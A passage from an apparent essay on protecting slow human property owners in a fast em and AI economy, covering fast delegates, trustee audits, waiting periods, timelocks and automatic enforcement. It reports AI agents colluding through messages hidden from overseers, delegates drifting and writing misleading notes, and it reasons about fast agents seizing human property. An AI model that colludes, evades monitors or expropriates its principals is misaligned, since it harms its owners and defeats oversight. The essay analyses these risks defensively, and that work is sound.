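| One year | 91% | 37% | 0.005% |

At k = 1,000, an agent gives a punishment one human year away about a 20,000th of its full weight. A $1 billion fine that was certain to come due then would trouble the agent no more than losing about $48,000 immediately. An em whose career lasts a subjective century would also have retired about eleven months before the fine was due.

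The figures depend on the discount rate. At 0.1 per cent per subjective year, the punishment would keep 37 per cent of its weight after a human year. Some AIs may hardly discount at all, especially if they have goals for the distant future, and delay would matter little to them. But they would also have more to gain from seizing property that keeps growing.

Fines are a partial exception, because money earns interest over calendar time. A firm that must pay $1 billion in a year, and can invest at 5 per cent a year, needs to set aside about $950 million now, however fast its managers think. If its investments double every month, it needs only about $244,000. A court could offset this by charging interest on the fine at the economy's growth rate. But it would also have to stop the firm from spending the money before paying the fine, and a human court could not do that in time.

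Hanson suggested a quicker punishment for uploads who refuse to repay their loans. If one copy of an upload defaulted on purpose, lenders could refuse credit to every copy, which would give the copies reason to watch each other. A fast lender could apply the rule within minutes, and a family of copies would outlast any single career.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a similar problem in space. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, so the threat of later punishment would do little to prevent it. The paper proposes putting a watchman on every spacecraft. Slow owners would likewise need police that operate as fast as the agents they watch.

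Humans could still threaten to do damage themselves. Filan and Assadi discussed how weak groups often do substantial damage even in wars they lose, and the more valuable the AIs' equipment is, the more damage humans could do. But an hour's drive to a data centre would give guards running at k = 1,000 six subjective weeks to stop the car, if they noticed it. Humans could deter fast agents directly only with something that took effect almost at once, such as control of the power supply. Otherwise they would depend on fast agents to deter each other, which again raises the question of why those agents would do so.

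### Retired ems as allies

Some fast agents would have a personal reason to respect slow owners, because they would later become slow owners themselves. Hanson described to MIT IDE how ems would retire to a slower speed after a subjective century of work. They would then live off savings in an economy run by faster minds, under laws they could no longer keep up with.

Hanson admits that ems do not expect to become human, whereas workers today do expect to grow old. In a passage that Caplan quotes, he answers that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans. The timing helps his case, because an em halfway through its career has only 50 subjective years, or about 18 human days, left before it retires. At a 1 per cent discount rate, it would give its retirement 61 per cent of full weight, more than 12,000 times the weight it would give to a punishment a human year away. An em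 might therefore care a great deal about whether retirees can keep their shares, even if it cares very little what a human court will do next year.

Retired ems could soon outnumber living humans. If a billion ems worked at any one time at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000), and each retired after a subjective century, ten billion would have retired within one human year. They could afford to keep running at human speed, because that takes about a thousandth of the computing power they needed at work.

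Retired ems would also be more capable allies than other humans. A retired em with savings could return to k = 1,000 to fight a lawsuit or a hostile bill. Nine hours at that speed would cost it about as much as a year at human speed. Its skills would be out of date, but it would at least have time to read the relevant documents.

Slow owners have several reasons not to count on fast ems to respect their property. Most working ems would be short-lived copies, and those that end after a few hours would have no retirement of their own to protect. Hanson expects ems to look down on slow speed, partly because retirees and humans are slow and bosses are fast. Fast ems might also protect the property of retired ems but not that of biological humans. Humans would then have to rely on family ties, shared registries, and the difficulty of writing a law that takes their shares without alarming ems who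 run at human speed and own the same shares.

AI agents not copied from brains may not want to retire. Assadi mentioned that they might, but did not want to rely on it. Filan pointed out that anyone who builds an AI to work would prefer one that never wants to stop. In an economy of such agents, human owners would lack retirees as allies, unless obsolete agents kept running on their savings.

### What humans spend and what they own

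Humans would be cheap to support because they would eat, travel and wear out their clothes at the same speed however fast the economy grew. If they kept spending as much each year as the whole world produces today, and the economy doubled every month, their spending would be about 0.02 per cent of output after a year. Fast agents would hardly notice the cost, though it could be higher if humans insisted on living on land that computing firms wanted.

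Hanson predicted in 1994 that if fast uploads could increase their wealth at a rate matching their speed, interest rates would rise and slower people would be tempted to save rather than spend. Humans who began with half of all wealth, earned the average return and spent almost nothing would still own about half after a year, so they would remain worth robbing. By the formula for when robbery is profitable, they would be protected only if the robbers faced an even chance of being robbed next, or if the robbery would cut output by about half.

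Fast agents could therefore take most of what humans own and still pay all their bills. Assadi discussed a precedent with Filan. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which he thought would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to hand over the rest in a half-forced sale. Assadi thinks this plan made economic sense, though not that it was just. Andrew Jackson's later policy of breaking treaties and taking nearly everything was worse for the United States, because other tribes learned from it that American promises were worthless.

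A partial seizure would also frighten other agents less. An em who expects a modest retirement might accept a rule that lets retirees keep a decent income but not a fortune, and human voters might accept it too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel expect private property to last while calling for heavy taxes on wealth, which he describes as the "nice" case of not respecting private property. Shared law would thus protect an ordinary standard of living better than it would protect large holdings.

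Humans who accepted such an arrangement would have given up the capital that made them worth bargaining with. India's princes gave up their states for a guaranteed income, which lasted about twenty years. Agents running at k = 1,000 would experience twenty years in about a week of human time. They would save almost nothing by stopping the payments, so they would be unlikely to stop them out of greed. But they would also lose very little if the payments stopped by mistake, so they might not hurry to correct it.

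## Delegates, waiting periods and other protections for slow owners

The most direct protection for a slow owner is to hire a delegate who works at the agents' speed and could notice within minutes that a pension had stopped, then demand that it restart. Alternatively, the law could make fast agents wait for humans, or owners could choose property that hardly needs defending. Each of these places some burden on the fast economy, and a jurisdiction that refuses to bear it may outgrow one that does.

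### Hiring a fast delegate

A delegate at k = 1,000 could read every notice, vote at every meeting and answer a lawsuit within thirty minutes. If its hardware were as efficient as a brain, it would use about $17,500 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A thousand small owners could share one for $17.50 each a year, and each would get a subjective year of its attention every human year. Hardware would cost extra, but owners could save money by running the delegate only when a simple program detected a change in the share register.

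The delegate might be an AI trustee or an em of the owner. An em begins with the owner's memories and tastes, so it needs few instructions. But it also remembers earning the money, and after managing the property for a subjective century while much less time passed for the owner, it might reasonably feel that the property was its own. An AI trustee has no such memories, but its loyalty depends on training that the owner cannot inspect.

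An em running 1,000 times faster than a human lives for 1,000 years between reports if it reports to its owner once a human year. In that time, the em would probably have retired and its job would have passed through several successors. Daily conversations would cut the gap to 2.7 subjective years. However, an hour's talk at human speed would take the em away from its work for six subjective weeks, unless it ran a slow copy of itself to do the talking.

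Nobody knows how quickly a delegate would drift from its owner's wishes. Trammell's figure of 0.5 per cent a year for old foundations, which includes seizure as well as drift, gives a rough idea. At that rate, a delegate at k = 1,000 would have a 1.4 per cent chance of no longer serving its owner after one human day, 34 per cent after a month and 99 per cent after a year.

The owner could limit drift by starting a fresh copy from the same saved scan every morning. No copy would then work for more than 2.7 subjective years. But each new copy would have to learn everything that had changed since the scan. After one human year, that would be a thousand subjective years of changes in law and business. The copy would learn most of this from notes left by earlier copies, and a copy that had drifted could write misleading notes.

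### Who checks the delegate

An owner who cannot follow a delegate's work can hire another to audit it, but then somebody has to audit the auditor. Adding more auditors does not solve this problem, though it can make betrayal less likely. Suppose an owner has three trustees, any two of whom can move the property, and each has a 5 per cent chance of turning dishonest within a human year. If they turn independently, the chance that at least two turn is 0.7 per cent. If all three run the same model and fail together, the chance is 5 per cent, so they give no more protection than a single trustee. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to about 0.01 per cent if the trustees turn independently, but there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one turns dishonest and can block any transfer.

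Independence is hard to achieve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents colluded through messages hidden from their overseer, and others in which models judged their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs. It recommends spreading the checks across different models, mechanisms and organisations. An owner would also need to replace trustees often, because even those who began as strangers would have a thousand subjective years in every human year to get to know each other.

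Paying a trustee can help if the money arrives soon enough. A fast agent may care as little about a bonus due in a human year as about a fine due then, but a payment due tomorrow keeps nearly all its value. An owner could therefore pay the trustee a small fee each human day, provided the register still showed the owner's title and the income had arrived. This would reward the trustee for keeping the property safe, but not for investing it well.

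*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more ambitious arrangement, in which AI intermediaries would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A fitness company, for example, would earn more if its members stayed healthy than if they merely kept paying. Slow owners could band together to gain bargaining power and pay their trustees on the same basis. But the intermediary that measured the results would itself be a delegate, and the owners would have to trust its measurements.

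Owners can also limit how long a delegate's authority lasts. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, an AI agent carries a digital credential that expires, so an agent cut off from its owner eventually loses its power to act. Any assistant it creates can have no more authority than the agent itself. Expiry would stop a forgotten delegate from trading for centuries, but it might also leave property undefended while its owner spent a week in hospital. Under a safer mandate, a delegate that went a human day without renewal could no longer sell or borrow, but could still vote against a merger or answer a lawsuit.

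### Guessing what owners would approve

Owners also need representation in decisions that affect all of them, such as changes to property law. Humans could not vote 250 times a year, but an AI representative could vote for them by predicting what they would approve.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) set out a way to do this for open questions, where nobody has listed the options in advance. A language model reads what people have written about an issue, predicts how strongly a given person would approve of a new statement, and writes statements that as many people as possible would approve of. A voting rule then uses these predictions and statements to choose a short list that represents everyone proportionally.

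Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, limited the total length of the list of statements. If 100 owners get a list of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. The procedure first looks for statements that enough people would approve of very strongly. When it finds one, it adds it to the list, sets those supporters aside as represented, and continues with everyone else, accepting weaker approval as it goes.

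Suppose a group is large enough to claim space for a statement that all its members like. If the model's predictions are perfect, at least one member is guaranteed a statement they like at least as much. Boehmer and colleagues proved that this guarantee weakens gradually as prediction errors grow, so that only bigger groups with stronger objections can be sure of representation. Their version used GPT-4o and beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and an online public consultation.

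*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested how well models can predict individual votes. It gave models information about real voters, such as age, education and politics, and asked the models to vote as those people would. In American presidential elections, the AI votes matched the real ones 84.5 per cent of the time. In Aarau, a Swiss city that let residents choose how to spend part of its budget, agreement on how to rank the projects was 28 per cent in a survey and under 6 per cent in the actual vote.

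The overall results matched better than the individual votes because many errors cancelled out. When Majumdar and colleagues chose Aarau's projects by rules that give each group of voters a proportional say, the results from AI and human votes agreed about 70 per cent of the time. AI votes were more useful as substitutes for people likely to abstain than for voters in general. This is encouraging for slow owners, who would miss most votes. The models in the test are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

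The cancelling of errors helps only with interests that many owners share. A representative might be right that humans oppose a tax on retirees' shares but wrong about whether a particular person wants to sell a field. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) also notes that people choose representatives based on a few opinions about a few issues, and those opinions may be a poor guide to the issues that come up later. In Aarau the models predicted votes on playgrounds and bus stops, which the voters could understand. A representative at k = 1,000 would soon have to predict what humans thought about institutions they had never heard of.

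Edelman and colleagues object that such representatives are not accountable to anyone and assume that people's preferences stay the same. They would rather record the values behind people's choices, along with judgements about which value is wiser in which situation. In one trial of this method, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. AI representatives could use this record to negotiate in real time and cite it to justify each decision. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far, and approval in one trial is weak evidence that people would accept a thousand subjective years of decisions based on such a record.

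### Making fast agents wait

A compulsory delay gives humans time to object without requiring them to trust a delegate. The last two columns of the table show how much growth others would miss if their investment lay idle during the delay.

| Delay | Experienced at k = 1,000 | Missed growth at 3% a year | Missed growth if the economy doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 days | almost none | 0.02% |
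| 1 day | 2.7 years | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 7 days | 19 years | 0.06% | 17% |
| 30 days | 82 years | 0.2% | 98% |

A delay does much less harm if the asset keeps working in the meantime. A factory can run as usual during the thirty days before its shares change hands, but a thirty-day wait for permission to build a factory nearly halves what the builder will have at the end.

*Circuit breakers* stop trading when prices move too far. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They did so four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. In January 2016 China's exchanges began to pause trading after a 5 per cent fall and to close for the day after 7 per cent, but investors hurried to sell before the exchanges shut. Both limits were reached twice within four trading days, and the regulator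 suspended the rule.

A fifteen-minute trading halt gives a professional trader time to think, but a sleeping owner would miss it. A circuit breaker for slow owners could instead depend on how much of their property was changing hands. For example, if more than 1 per cent of human-held shares were transferred in a day without their owners' signatures, the registry could freeze the rest until humans had investigated. Agents who knew the threshold could still take 0.9 per cent of the remaining shares each day, which would leave humans with under 4 per cent of their original holdings after a year. The rule would also need a yearly limit.

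The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* to end the races between high-frequency traders. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. Orders that arrive early in the interval have no advantage over later ones. A trader who is 100 millionths of a second faster than a rival benefits only if news breaks in the last 100 millionths of a second, which is a thousandth of a tenth-of-a-second interval. According to the London study of trading races, such a design should make trading cheaper.

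An auction held once a day would let a human bid alongside fast agents, but it would remove only their advantage of acting first. An agent at k = 1,000 would still have 2.7 subjective years to study the day's news, so the human would often be bidding against someone who knew much more.

On blockchains, a *timelock* is a program that holds an approved decision for a fixed time before carrying it out. Beanstalk's depositors had no such delay. Compound, a lending project on Ethereum, has a two-day timelock. In July 2024 a group of its token holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of the project's tokens into a scheme the group had designed. Opponents used the delay to negotiate, and the group's leader cancelled the transfer in exchange for concessions.

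The same protection had hurt Compound three years earlier, when an update contained a bug that overpaid some users by tens of millions of dollars. Everyone could see the money leaving, but nobody could stop it quickly because any correction needed about a week of voting and waiting. A better rule would delay transfers but let somebody freeze them at once. That person would be another delegate who could do damage, though a freeze is usually easier to undo than a transfer.

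*Challenge periods* combine a delay with hired watchers. Arbitrum, for example, handles transactions away from Ethereum's main ledger to save money. An operator posts the results on the main ledger, and they become final after about a week unless somebody challenges them. A dishonest operator loses a deposit, part of which can reward the challenger. A slow owner could be inactive for most of that week, because a single honest watcher is enough to stop a fraud. If three independent watchers each missed 10 per cent of frauds, together they would miss one in a thousand.

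Arbitrum also has a method for settling disputes. The two sides repeatedly split the disputed calculation in half and keep the half they disagree about. Thirty rounds reduce a billion steps to one, which a referee with very little computing power can check. Two fast delegates arguing over a fund's accounts could narrow their dispute in the same way to one entry that a human judge could understand. This partly answers the question of who checks the delegates, but it works only when every step has a definite right answer. It could show that a manager had added up the assets wrongly, but not that the manager had sold them for too little.

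Watchers also need a reason to keep watching when nothing goes wrong. If a watcher costs $17,500 a year, frauds occur once a century, and catching one pays $1 million, the expected reward is only $10,000 a year. Watchers would give up, and fraud would then become profitable. Owners could pay a regular retainer, or plant occasional false claims with a reward for finding them.

Constitutions slow down legislators. Sweden's parliament must normally pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. This works as a delay because elections are years apart. If fast agents voted too, they could hold an election overnight, so a constitution meant to protect humans should set the waiting period in calendar days. It would also have to last longer, in agent time, than national constitutions usually do. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions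 since 1789 have had an expected life of about 19 years. At k = 1,000, 19 years of agent time pass in about a calendar week.

Another option is to keep fast agents in partly separate markets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving AI agents their own currency, so that a crash among them would not immediately spread to everyone else. They argue that people must set up such barriers beforehand, because agents will often act too fast for humans to supervise. But a fully sealed market would be useless to humans, and any opening that lets profits out could also let losses out. Slow owners who stayed out of the agents' market would be safer, but they would miss much of the growth that was supposed to pay for their retirement.

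### A cap on fast writers

In October 2026 arXiv, the largest server for scientific papers that have not yet been through peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month so that the volunteers who check papers could keep up. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explained that before AI, nobody could write papers fast enough to overwhelm them. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The papers submitted in September 2026 produced almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit was a stopgap while arXiv improved its tools.

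Submissions rose by another 4 per cent in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap did not bring submissions back down to the level the volunteers could handle before, though they might have risen more without it, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by having co-authors take turns submitting. Ten co-authors can submit twenty papers a month between them. Ems could evade a per-person limit even more easily by copying themselves.

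Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap punishes the wrong people. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so an honest researcher can lose half a month's allowance to one volunteer's doubtful decision, while a company that mass-produces papers rotates its submitters. Avasthi would rather speed up screening by having machines check whether the statistics match the data and by moving papers with a full record of how the work was done through faster. Slow owners have the same choice between delaying fast agents and relying on fast checkers. arXiv's managers treat the delay as a stopgap until they have better checkers.

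A limit based on how much an owner can read would be harder to evade. A property registry could accept at most one change a day to any owner's rights, however many agents proposed changes. The agents would then put as much as they could into each change, so the registry would have to limit length too. Agents would also compete for the daily slot, and a harmless correction might wait months behind more profitable changes.

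### Property that needs little defence

Claims that depend on fewer conditions give a fast agent fewer openings. Suppose a claim depends on five separate conditions, such as a working registry and a solvent insurer, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing per subjective year. At k = 1,000, the claim has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a human year. With a single condition, the chance is 37 per cent. Simpler claims therefore tend to last much longer, but even a claim with one condition is very unlikely to last a human lifetime.

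A claim is also safer if many people share it. Alaska has paid every resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who want to cut it risk angering nearly every voter. The governor still halved the dividend during a budget shortage in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. The fund was safer because the state constitution protects its capital. In an em economy, every new copy would shrink an equal payment per head, so humans might do better to own the same shares as the ems.

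Finally, software could enforce a claim automatically. Blycha and colleagues propose such a system for AI agents. They report that banks have begun to block customers' agents because there is no agreed way to establish what the customer authorised or who pays for mistakes. In their design, a public registry would link every AI agent to a responsible person or company. A contract written in both ordinary language and code would set out what the agent may do. Software attached to the agent would check each act against the contract before it happens, then allow it, refuse it, refer it to the responsible person, or pass it to a central system that has more information.

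For example, an owner might let an agent spend up to $10,000 at a time with approved firms, but require a signature for any sale of land. The software would immediately allow an $8,000 repair by an approved firm, but would send a proposed land sale to the owner. If the owner approved, the software would carry out only that exact sale. Part of the system could learn from the owner's past decisions, but that part could only add restrictions on the agent.

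The number of referrals would soon become a problem. An agent at k = 1,000 that acts once per subjective minute takes 1.44 million actions in a human day. If one in 10,000 needed approval, the owner would face 144 requests a day and would probably start approving them without reading them. Blycha and colleagues would set a maximum rate, above which the agent's powers shrink or a second person must approve. They accept that no software can make someone think properly about a request.

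They compare writing such rules with choosing in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because the investors who lost money in the flash crash had also chosen their prices in advance. Rules written in advance leave out whatever their author did not foresee. The design lets an AI system apply vaguer standards, such as whether a price is misleading, but the owner then has to trust the AI's judgement.

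Automatic enforcement would also do little to protect owners from a change in the law. Each contract in the design can refer to the law in force at the time of each act. If a fast legislature abolished human dividends, the software would stop paying them immediately, without the delays and appeals that often give owners time to fight back. Owners could ask for contracts fixed to the law on the day they signed, but governments rarely let people opt out of future laws.

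The system is also largely untested. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm it prevents, but have not yet published the results. They still need to prove formally that agents cannot gain extra powers by delegating, and work out what happens if the operator of the central system is dishonest. Agents outside the registry could ignore the rules, although registered firms could refuse to deal with them.

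### Competition from places that don't wait

Edelman and colleagues warn that countries which rely on human decision cycles "could struggle to compete". Even short delays compound in a fast economy. Suppose two jurisdictions start with economies of the same size. One economy doubles every 30 days, and the other takes 33 because human approval adds three days to each doubling. After a year the first has grown about 4,600-fold and the second about 2,100-fold. After five years the second is about 2 per cent of the size of the first.

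The gap between the slower and faster economies depends on what has to wait. If only one project in ten needs the three-day approval, the slower economy is still about two thirds as large as the faster one after five years. Rules that delay changes of ownership but let factories and computers keep working would slow the economy even less. Fast delegates hardly slow it, so competition threatens them much less than it threatens waiting periods.

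A human can be better off owning property in a smaller economy. If a claim has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting the year in the fast jurisdiction and a 95 per cent chance in the slow one, an owner's expected wealth is more than sixty times higher in the slow one. The fast jurisdiction would be the better choice only if it preserved more than 44 per cent of claims. Governments therefore have a reason to protect human owners while humans own most of the world's capital. That reason weakens as the human share falls, and the larger economy could eventually outbid the smaller one for energy or threaten it with force.

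Jurisdictions could agree to wait together, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single country or company controls how separate the agents' economy is from the human one, so everyone has to cooperate to keep them apart. If countries with 90 per cent of the world economy accepted the three-day delay and the rest did not, the rest would produce more than half of the world's output in under three years. To prevent this, members of the agreement would have to refuse to trade with outsiders or recognise their property titles, and the refusal would have to slow outsiders' growth by as much as the delay slowed members' growth. It would hurt outsiders most at the beginning, while members still had most of what outsiders needed to buy.
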